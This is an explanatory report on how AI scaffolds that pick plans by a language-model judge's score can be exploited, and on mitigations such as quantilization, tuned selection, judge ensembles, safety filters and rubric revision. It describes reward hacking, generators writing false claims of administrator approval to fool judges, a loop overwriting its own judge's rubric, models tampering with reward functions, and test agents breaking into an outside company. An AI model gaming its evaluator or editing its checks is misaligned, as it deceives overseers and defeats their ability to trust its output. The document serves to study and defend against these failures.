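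Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained with rewards need not want them, because each update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, the computations that led it to do so are mostly about trash, so those grow stronger. The robot may later discover that someone delivers the reward by pressing a button, but it has no reason to seize the button unless thoughts about reward were already producing its successes.

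One objection is that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every highly rated migration plan compares the two databases row by row, training favors a liking for such comparisons as much as a liking for high scores. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but did not produce people who make reproduction their overriding aim.

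*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates the claim more narrowly, saying that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often they do. A comment on *when is reward ever the optimization target* rejects the stronger version on the grounds of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that keeps learning as it runs. Such a network could well treat reward as its target. This seems most relevant to refinement loops, where the model can read its scores and adjust to them.

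These points are no reassurance about a program that chooses plans by score. If someone reversed the sign of every score, a model that had finished training would write the same plans as before, but a best-of-four program would immediately start running the worst-rated plan. The program uses the judge's scores in every decision, so it does not have to learn to follow them.

Turner accepts the difference. His claim covers policy-gradient methods, such as the one above, that do not plan with a model of the world. He regards AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all possible futures, as a true reward maximizer. For systems in between, he suggests that it probably depends on how much of the computation is search at the moment of choice, though he doesn't expect tree search guided by a neural network to produce a reward maximizer. Critics answer that his claim leaves out the agents that matter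 most, since capable agents plan.

### Turner's argument against grader-optimizers

In a separate 2022 argument, Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy study. As the second version gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates time spent near the teacher. If he becomes clever enough, he finds some meaningless act that she would rate at ten million, and doing it is consistent with his aim, which was always a high rating.

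An agent like the second boy is a grader-optimizer. The argument against building one starts from its aim, which is to find plans that get high evaluations. The agent cares about diamonds, strawberries or customer records only insofar as they affect the evaluator's ratings.

It then assumes that any evaluator people can build will overrate some plans. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the agent. He thought a simple task would not help much, because even an evaluator of plans for moving a single strawberry has to assess every other effect a plan might have, including effects on the evaluator's own judgment.

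The last premise is that a strong search will find the overrated plans. If these outscore the good ones, the agent prefers them. The agent doesn't need to tamper with a machine or a file for this to happen. Even if the score were what an imaginary Einstein would say after thinking about the plan for a while, the agent would still look for plans that would fool him.

Turner also objects to the design itself, because it makes two parts of the system work against each other. One part searches for ways to fool the other, which has to divert effort to preventing this.

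Turner accepts an exception to the premise about evaluators. An evaluator that gives a 1 to a single plan people wrote in advance and a 0 to everything else could not be fooled, but it would be useless for finding plans that people could not have written themselves. Another option is to cap the score so that good plans and deceptive ones tie at the top, but Turner expects many bad plans to reach the cap too.

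Of the argument's premises, the one about search depends most on the scaffold. Turner himself says the problem comes in degrees. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but this is unlikely to be a disaster. Choosing the best of four plans can make a deceptive plan at most four times as likely as it would be from the generator alone. So the argument implies a modest bias for that kind of scaffold, and catastrophe only for a far stronger search.

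### What the replies change

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that the argument identifies a real risk but not that it favors another design. Any method has to use people's information about what is good to influence which plans an agent carries out, and every way of doing this can go wrong. The mother who tries to give her son good values may instead teach him to value difficulty, so that he enrolls in harder and harder courses and his grades fall. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones may reward an agent for making pictures.

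Turner answered that values do not have to be exact. A person can love their mother without loving her in some perfectly correct way, and an agent that values diamonds tries to avoid mistakes about them, whereas a grader-optimizer looks for mistakes. Shah gave the example of an agent that considers a cheaper process which leaves impurities in its diamonds. The agent sees this as a question about what counts as a diamond, but to the people who built it, the agent is probing for places where its idea of a diamond differs from theirs. Turner's distinction affects how hard an agent will look for errors in an evaluator, but it does not show that instilled values will be closer to what people wanted.

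Shah pointed out that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because the plans are not random and safety depends on how the agent generated them. This applies directly to scaffolds. The false claim of an administrator's approval rarely turned up in a set of four drafts when the generator wrote it once in 1,000 drafts. If something led the generator to write it in half of its drafts, a set of four would contain it 94% of the time, even though the search would be no larger.

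He also thought an evaluator could be good enough without being perfect. It only has to withstand the agent it is evaluating, and it could see both the plan and the reasoning behind it. A prompted judge often gets only the finished text.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suspected that Turner's real target was simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of plans. After the two talked, Turner clarified in December 2022 that an agent can use a grader without making the grader's output its main or only aim. For example, a man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if all he wanted in life was to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

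Wei Dai pointed out that people fall for scams and strange ideologies even though they consider few plans and do not try to deceive themselves. Turner replied that in most such cases someone else has optimized the idea to win them over. A scaffold can reproduce that situation when its generator optimizes plans to win the judge's approval.

With Turner's clarification, the label only partly fits an ordinary scaffold. Turner's argument requires an agent that both aims for a high score and can invent plans that would raise it. The selection code compares only scores but cannot invent plans, while the generator can invent plans but is prompted to produce a good migration rather than a high score.

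### Four tests

A developer can find out how close a particular scaffold comes to that by changing one thing at a time.

The judge's score is an objective in the planning sense if changing the scores of a fixed set of candidate plans changes which plan the agent chooses. This test does not show what objectives the model generating the plans might have.

One test is whether behavior changes when the rubric does. Suppose the shop's rubric starts to favor speed over safety. In best-of-n, the judge will choose faster plans, but only from drafts the generator would have written anyway. If the generator starts drafting faster plans, the rubric is influencing the generator, perhaps through a critique or its prompt. Even then, the generator may be treating the new rubric as an instruction from the user, so the change doesn't show that it is pursuing high scores.

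Testing whether a generator puts the score or the task first requires a case where the two conflict. Suppose the generator knows that the rubric deducts points for any step longer than an hour, that a row-by-row comparison takes three hours, and that the shop would accept a low score to keep its records intact. A generator that regularly drops the comparison is putting the score first. This test follows Turner's definition of a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

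Researchers can test whether the generator tailors its plans to the judge by giving it the same task twice and changing only the description of who will assess the plan, for example a database administrator in one prompt and a small language model that cannot open files in the other. If the plan for the small model contains more assurances and less verification, the generator is adapting to the judge's weaknesses. Some adjustment is harmless, since good writers also adapt to their readers.

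The system might try to influence the judge by addressing text to it, making false claims or editing the files that the judge reads. A single false claim is weak evidence of this, because the generator might have written it without any judge. The developer needs to know whether such claims become more common when the generator is told about a judge.

The four arrangements give different results:

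| Arrangement | Does the score decide? | Does output follow a new rubric? | Can the generator model the judge? | Can the system influence the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes, apart from ties | Within the range of the drafts | Only from training or its prompt | Through wording that a draft happens to contain |
| Tree search | At each step, sometimes with other signals | Further, as small choices add up | Only from training or its prompt | Through wording, or actions in a live environment |
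| Refinement loop | Often only when to stop | Strongly, through the critique | Yes, from the critiques | Yes, by answering a critique with a false claim |
| Acceptance gate | Yes | Gradually, over many cycles | Yes, if the gate gives reasons | Yes, if the agent can edit what the judge reads |

In Self-Refine's refinement loop, the score barely functions as an objective, because the loop normally returns the last draft whatever its score. The critique has far more influence, and the generator can use it to model the judge. Planners that score predicted outcomes, such as WebDreamer, fall in the same category as tree search. Their objective is explicit, but the model that proposes the actions need not optimize for it.

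A system can also affect its judge without any part of the system intending to. Wahi's prompt-rewriting loop disabled its own evaluator when it replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, but this does not show that the model that proposed the edit wanted to disable the evaluator.

One commenter on Turner's essays wrote that everyone does what feels like a good idea at the time, but only a hedonist makes that feeling the aim. Similarly, best-of-n always runs the plan with the highest score, but we would need evidence from the drafts themselves to say that its generator seeks a high score.

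If only the system as a whole optimizes for the judge's score, single drafts should look normal, and removing the judge should remove the effect. If the generator itself optimizes for the score, its single drafts should already contain the exploits, and it may write them even when no judge is selecting among them.

### Optimization through weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against the same flawed score: changing weights, selecting among outputs, and revising prompts that the system will use again. All three make high-scoring outputs more common, but they differ in where the result is stored. Training stores it in the weights, where it is hard to read. Selection can leave the generator unchanged and has to be repeated for each job. A revised prompt is text that anyone can read and undo, though a reader may not foresee how a one-line change will affect the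 output.

As with best-of-n, how far a method moves the output does not determine how much it exploits the scorer. Suppose a generator writes three worthless outputs equally often, and the scorer wrongly gives the second a 1 and the others a 0. One policy writes them 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, which is 0.28 nats from the generator. Another writes them 33%, 40% and 27% of the time, which is only 0.013 nats away. The second policy has the larger average overestimate, 0.40 against 0.15, because it writes the overrated output more often.

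We can prove only that if one method can produce every output another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. Nobody has shown that real training and real prompts meet this condition, and a method may never find the worst output it could produce.

Wahi also applies the comparison to the five-output example from the discussion of best-of-n, where scorer A overrates rare outputs and scorer B overrates the most common one. Simple formulas stand in for training and for prompting. At the largest budgets in the example, the average true quality is:

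| Scorer | One draft | Training | Selection | Prompting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With scorer A, training and selection first raise quality to about 0.67 and 0.68, then lose most or all of the gain. Prompting looks much safer only because the example limits how far it can go. With an unlimited budget, all three formulas would converge to the same output, which has a quality of 0.10. The differences in the table therefore reflect where each method stops as much as the method itself, and the example involves no language model.

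There is little evidence from real models. Wahi cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. A widely quoted 25-fold gap comes from the experiment's social-media example, and Wahi warns against applying it to reinforcement learning in general.

Real systems often combine the three. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of drafts with an exploit from 0.1% to 5%, and the judge always scores those drafts above the others. Best-of-four then returns a draft with an exploit 19% of the time. If the developer trains the generator to reproduce the winning outputs, 19% of its single drafts will contain an exploit, and best-of-four will return such a draft 56% of the time. The judge's score is then a training signal as well as an objective, although no judge call directly changed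 a weight.

### Score-seeking that a generator learned in training

The model that generates plans in a scaffold built in 2026 is rarely neutral. Many models have already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, some of it against judges and tests like those in the scaffold, so they could have a habit of writing for a grader before they draft the first plan. R1-Zero used loopholes much more often than DeepSeek-V3, which is consistent with this.

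Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He thought then that an agent would have learned nothing about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward were unlikely to become its main motive. But language models are trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts from the start. Another reason for his change of view is that a developer could tell a model to pursue reward.

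Turner still separates it from most of what people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to meet a specification. It doesn't have to care about the reward for passing. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its evaluation, then gave it access to its reward function. The model altered the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his claim. It is fairly good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but a model can seek high scores without touching the code that calculates them.

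A model's written reasoning is not enough to show whether a judge's score functions as a reward. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should add a summary" could be stating a real aim, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in stories, or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. Such interest is a reason to run the conflict test above, in which getting a high score and doing the task well require different actions.

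The scaffold's output depends first on how often the exploit appears in single drafts. If training has raised the rate of false claims of approval from one draft in 1,000 to one in five, best-of-four will return such a claim more often than not, even though the selection rule and judge are unchanged. A developer who measures only the final output might blame the judge for behavior that was already present in the generator, so it is worth sampling some drafts with no judge and no mention of one.

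### Goals and reviews in plain language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built around language models reduce the risk of catastrophe, because people can give them goals in ordinary language and read their plans. A person can tell such an agent to "move the records without losing any" without having to translate that goal into a mathematical reward or hope that training instills it.

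Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of such agents, proposed in the same year that a fresh copy of the model review each plan for safety as well as effectiveness. The review might cover how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect would be. Other copies would estimate how likely each failure is, and the program would average the estimates and consult a person if the danger passed a threshold. Herd compares the reviewer to a newcomer who has not sat through a committee's meetings. Since developers want plans checked for effectiveness anyway, the safety check should add little extra work.

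A new rubric for a prompted judge takes effect on the next call, without retraining, and people can read it. Models also capture the meaning of ordinary words far better than a hand-written formula could. In the essay experiment, a judge that had not seen the shared dialogue stayed closer to human raters than one that had, which supports the idea of using a newcomer as the judge.

The objection is that a judge has to interpret the prompt, and the program then optimizes against that interpretation. Suppose some of the shop's records have malformed dates, and a plan replaces those dates with blanks. It is unclear whether this counts as losing records, but if the judge counts only missing rows, the plan gets full marks. Drawing more drafts will not correct this, because it will find faster plans that blank out the dates.

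A fresh reviewer has no stake in the earlier discussion, but if it is a copy of the generator, it may well misread the goal in the same way, just as judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. Herd acknowledged that a plan could contain text that steers its reviewer, that developers would be tempted to loosen a review that rejects too many plans, and that an agent might interpret its goals differently from the people who wrote them. He did not consider internal review reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised, and he wanted outside review and an agent that accepts correction.

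His case also assumed an agent without further reinforcement learning, a condition that has become less common. He wrote that such an agent is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewers. This fairly describes a scaffold around a model trained mainly to predict text. If developers have trained the model to satisfy graders, however, the goal stated in the prompt competes with whatever that training instilled, and reviewers cannot tell from the prompt which one is producing the plan.

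## Ways to limit the exploitation of a judge

A developer who suspects that the shop's judge overrates some plans, but doesn't know which, can still reduce the damage. The simplest change is to have the agent sometimes choose a plan other than the one with the highest score.

### Choosing at random from the best drafts

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a selection rule called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. The rule discards nine-tenths of the generator's probability and scales up the rest, so no output y can become more than ten times as likely as it was. In general,

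Q(y) ≤ π(y) / q

where π is the generator's distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Now let C(y) be any cost of an output that the judge's score misses. If this cost is never negative, its average obeys the same limit:

E_Q[C] ≤ E_π[C] / q

The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of a single draft when q = 0.1 and 100 times when q = 0.01, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The developer does not need to know which outputs are harmful.

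Suppose one draft in 1,000 includes a false claim of an administrator's approval, and running such a plan costs the shop $20,000. Running one draft chosen at random would cost $20 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cost at most $200 on average, however highly the judge scores the false claim. If the judge scores the false claim highest, a program that runs the top-scoring draft from a very large number would lose nearly $20,000 on average.

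Best-of-ten has the same tenfold limit, but a quantilizer obtains a higher average score within it. A program can quantilize approximately by drafting 100 plans and choosing at random among the ten best. A cheaper way is to set a pass mark that one draft in ten reaches, and to run the first plan that passes. The table applies these rules to the earlier worked example, where the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with quality and the exploited plan is 3 standard deviations worse than average:

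| Selection rule | Drafts, on average | Chance of selecting the exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.38 |
| First draft to reach the top-tenth mark | 10 | 1.0% | 0.44 |
| Best of 30 | 30 | 3.0% | 0.45 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.33 |
| Random choice from the ten best of 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.43 |

A pass mark set at the top tenth of scores does nearly as well as best-of-30 with a third of the drafts. However, the program needs a separate pass mark for each task, because a judge may score every plan for one task higher than every plan for another.

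Quantilization's guarantee depends on how often the generator writes bad plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, but a scaffold has only its generator's drafts. If training has made the generator write false claims of approval in one draft in five, a limit of ten times that rate is over 100% and rules out nothing.

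The limit also weakens over a series of choices. A quantilizer that picks each of ten steps from the best tenth can make a particular plan up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so it should choose among complete plans instead of individual steps.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the assumption about losses. Suppose some plans are far better than their scores and others far worse. These errors can cancel out on average across all drafts, even when the top-scoring tenth contains only overrated plans. A quantilizer then has no guarantee, so only a random draft has one. If losses have a fixed limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either the top-scoring plan or a random draft.

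Carey also tested the idea on three simulated games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. Quantilizers did better by the true measure than reinforcement-learning agents that maximized a flawed measure. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game to which the guarantee applied. The networks learned from limited samples of play, which adds errors that the theory doesn't account for.

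Weaker selection also loses some real improvement. In the worked example without the exploit, best-of-100 gains 0.68 standard deviations, while a random choice from the ten best of those plans gains 0.47. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on the amount of optimization to be cost-effective, because they restrict good planning along with bad. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that quantilizing a generative model adds little optimization for its cost, so the money would probably be better spent on a bigger model. These objections are strongest for systems that need a powerful search and weaker for a scaffold that draws ten plans, which has much less improvement to lose.

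### Tuning the strength of selection

How much selection is too much depends on the judge, so Khalaf and colleagues set the amount from data. One of their methods is soft best-of-n. The program draws n drafts with scores s₁ to sₙ and picks draft i with probability

e^(λ·sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ·sⱼ)

With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 1, a plan that scores 9 is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as a plan that scores 7. At λ = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times as likely.

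They also propose best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of drafts instead. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the highest-scoring of that many drafts. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the average score it achieves. The developer has to set only μ.

Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of drafts with both the judge's score and a measure of true quality. It replaces each score with the draft's rank, from 0 to 1, and calculates how average quality would change with λ, μ or n. It then solves for the setting at which the change is zero. For soft best-of-n, the condition is

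Cov(true quality, rank) = 0

under the distribution of selected drafts. Below that setting, a higher rank among the selected drafts still goes with higher quality, so stronger selection helps.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made a reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From around 50 drafts upward, tuned soft selection improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-n. They also tested small trained reward models, using a larger reward model's scores as a substitute for true quality. Tuning found the peak when quality rose and then fell, but when selecting by the small model's scores always lowered quality, the best setting was to pick a draft at random. The generator was a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and none of the scorers was a prompted judge.

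The calibration happens only once, but it requires a measure of quality, and the developer used a judge because no such measure was available. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the labels from a language-model judge or an expensive reward model. This makes sense when a weak judge scores plans in routine use and a much better one labels the calibration sample, though the tuned setting will then reflect the better judge's errors.

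Tuning is best suited to errors common enough to appear in a labeled sample of practical size. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 drafts, the sample needs about 3,000 drafts for a 95% chance of including at least one example. Without an example, the procedure will not limit selection to prevent that exploit.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Another approach keeps the selection rule but changes the score. Yu and colleagues proposed one such method, called caution, in April 2026, on the theory that a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually handles.

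The method starts by collecting ordinary answers from the generator. A small network, the predictor, then learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. It becomes good at this for typical answers but remains bad at it for strange ones, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. When the program later chooses among candidates, it subtracts a multiple of that error from the score:

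cautious score = r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, T is its internal representation of the answer, and P is the predictor's estimate of T. The program returns the answer with the highest cautious score. Training the predictor requires prompts but no correct answers.

The test used Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and OASST, the 2023 reward model whose choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. The predictor learned only from grade-school math problems. With 512 candidates per question, accuracy was:

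| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, the program did best when it returned the most typical answer without using the reward model. The method therefore prevented most of the damage there by overriding a reward model whose scores made the results worse. On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty worked slightly better than using the penalty alone.

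Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required a final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong answer that did not follow that form. The reward model ranked that answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A correct answer in the required form rose from 976th to first. A few lines of code could have enforced the format without a predictor.

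The larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but led to slightly worse selection, apparently because they could also reproduce the representations of unusual answers. The choice of representation matters too. With a randomly initialized network in place of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K never got above 75% at 512 candidates, whatever the weight of the penalty.

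The penalty lowers the scores of unusual plans whether they are good or bad. Suppose an unusual plan copies the shop's records with a tool that few drafts mention, and deserves its score of 9. With a penalty of 1.5 points, it loses to an ordinary plan with an 8. The method also misses common errors. If the generator pads one plan in five, padding is common enough that the predictor will learn to predict it.

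Caution would need some adaptation to work with a prompted judge. Commercial models generally don't reveal their internal representations, so the developer would need to take representations from an open model instead. The poor results with random features suggest that not every substitute for the judge's own representations would work.

### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make any one mistake matter less. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much less. Let J judges have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The variance of the error in their average score is

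σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of J judges whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above about 1.7.

The limit on lucky scores used earlier for self-improving loops also shows how averaging judges' scores affects selection. If the error in the average score has variance v and no heavy tail, the winner of K drafts is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any amount by which the judges overrate all drafts for that task. For sixteen drafts and a typical error of 1 point per judge, the limit is 2.4 points with one judge. Averaging five judges lowers it to 1.1 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.9 if their errors have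 a correlation of 0.6.

A developer who looks for plans on which the judges disagree can find only the errors that the judges do not share. If all five judges give plan 3 a 9, the plan may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all five may have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Detecting an error that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If the developer subtracts this measure from the judges' scores, its errors look exactly like a shared error among the judges. Using two outside measures with independent errors solves this, because only the judges' errors then appear in both comparisons. A test on a copy of the database and an administrator's rating would be a sensible pair, but two closely related language models would not, because they are likely to make similar errors.

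The evidence on current judges is discouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared prompted judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. The three main prompted judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all fast, cheap models from 2026. All the judges applied the same criteria to 5,003 human-labelled items, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

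When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the prompted judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

Sending uncertain cases to a second judge helped very little. Even with thresholds chosen after seeing the results, combining a decision model with a cheap prompted judge gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. With the more expensive models as the second judge, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

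Some of these shared errors may be differences in grading convention. The human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges used rewritten rubrics and mostly gave lower grades than people did. A judge that marks every essay one level too low still ranks the essays correctly. The 96% covers only the most confident errors, so overlap across all errors is probably lower. But confident errors matter most for a scaffold, because a plan that a judge confidently overrates is likely to win. If other judges repeat the error, adding their votes will not keep that plan from being chosen.

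Using several judges still helps against random error and the quirks of a single judge. Giving one judge different information, such as the result of running a program, probably does more to reduce shared errors. Such results made GPT-3.5 much more accurate in the database-query test.

### A second scorer as a filter

A scaffold can also let a second scorer veto plans. In the shop's case, a safety judge would first reject plans that might lose records, and the program would then run the highest-scoring plan that remained. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes what happens when the second scorer, like the first, makes mistakes.

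The filter will sometimes pass an unsafe plan. If the quality judge doesn't favor unsafe plans, they will win about as often as they appear among the plans that pass. But suppose that 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe draft. The chance that at least one such draft is present, and so an unsafe plan wins, is 63% with 100 drafts and 99% with 500. The filter's average accuracy hardly matters here. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the filter and the judge both have arbitrarily small average errors, but with enough drafts the program still almost always selects an unsafe output. In their tests with language models, the chance that an unsafe output outranked every safe one rose with the number of drafts, and this accounted for most of the growth in unsafe choices.

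A plan that skips the slow comparison of the two databases is shorter and faster to run, and the quality judge may score it higher for that reason.

Weaker selection among the surviving plans limits the second half of the problem. Let κ be the unsafe share of the plans that pass. If the selection method's coverage coefficient, a measure of how strongly it concentrates on a few outputs, is C, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most

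κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

whatever the number of drafts. A random choice among the survivors has C = 1 and is unsafe with probability κ. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%. Choosing at random from the better half of the survivors also has C = 2, but the quantilizer's own limit of κ/q is tighter and keeps the risk to 2%. Neither method can get rid of the unsafe plans that have already passed.

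An imperfect filter can still help. If it catches nine of every ten plans that falsely claim approval, the claim survives in about one draft in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. In the earlier best-of-n example, quality then peaks at about 230 drafts instead of about 30. This assumes that the filter can detect the false claim, but a safety judge built on the same model as the quality judge may well miss it too. A program that looks up the approval in the shop's records would not depend on how the plan is written.

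### Repairing the rubric

*Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) has the model rewrite the judge's rubric, which the methods so far all accept as given. The model first answers the task using the existing rubric, then critiques its answer by the same rubric. Given the task, rubric, answer and critique, it then revises the rubric. Finally, it answers the task again using only the revised version. The idea is that a flaw in the rubric is easier to see when an answer exploits it and a critique defends that answer.

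Gallego tested this on creative writing by hiding a trap in each rubric: a piece of code that promised the maximum score to any text containing a particular irrelevant word. The table gives the share of texts that contained the word, with 48 tasks per model:

| Model | Before | With a warning not to exploit the rubric | After the rubric's revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
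| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The average fell from 59% to about 3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judging with the original rubric and no trap, gave the later texts equal or higher scores.

In a second test, Gallego added a note to the instructions of two coding agents, claiming that a benchmark measured whether their texts ended with a question to the user. The agent based on o3 complied in 63% of cases and the one based on Claude Sonnet 4 in 75%. After the instructions were revised, both rates fell to zero, but each agent had only eight tasks.

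These traps were unusually easy to find. A promise of full marks for one arbitrary word looks out of place in a rubric, and deleting it solves the problem. Ending a file with a question is arguably not exploitation, since the agent's instructions appeared to ask for it. The shop's rubric has a subtler flaw. It gives credit for mentioning verification, so plan 3 earns credit even though it verifies nothing. The criterion looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't noticed this. If a model accepts plan 3 as good work, nothing will prompt it to change the rubric.

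The comparison also does not show whether the exploited answer and its critique are needed. Revision worked much better than a warning against exploitation, but asking the model to clean up the rubric before writing anything might have worked just as well.

Letting a model edit the criteria for its own work is risky. In Wahi's loop, the optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. But the rubric needs revising only once for each type of task, so a person can read the new version before the scaffold uses it.

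### What each method needs, and where it fits

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A generator that rarely writes harmful plans, and a pass mark for the task | Best-of-n on complete plans |
| Tuned selection | True quality for a sample of drafts | Best-of-n on a recurring type of task |
| Caution | A set of typical drafts, and a model whose internal representations are readable | Best-of-n with many drafts |
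| Several judges | An outside measure of how far their errors overlap | Any arrangement where random error is large |
| Second scorer as a filter | How often bad plans pass, and how the first judge scores them | Best-of-n and acceptance gates |
| Rubric revision | A person who can tell a repaired rubric from a weakened one | Any arrangement, before it goes into use |

Refinement loops are the hardest to protect, because most of these guarantees assume that drafts come from a fixed distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the judge's errors stay within the same bounds whatever happened earlier in the search. The essay experiment suggests that this condition can fail when the judge and the author share a history. For these loops, giving the judge a separate context and a skeptical prompt is therefore a better first step than using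 a cleverer selection rule.

Tree search has a similar problem because small permitted shifts multiply across steps. The developer can apply a filter or a quantilizer to the finished plans, but this will not recover good branches that the judge has already removed. At an acceptance gate, where a wrong verdict stays in the system, an outside check is usually more useful than another opinion.

The benefit of these measures depends on how many plans the program draws. In the worked example, the rare exploit reduced the expected gain by only about 0.01 standard deviations when the program chose the best of four drafts, and by 0.35 when it chose the best of 100. Even perfect protection against the exploit could recover no more than these losses. A developer who draws only a few plans will probably gain more by improving the rubric, or by letting the judge see test results, than by changing how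 the program selects a plan.
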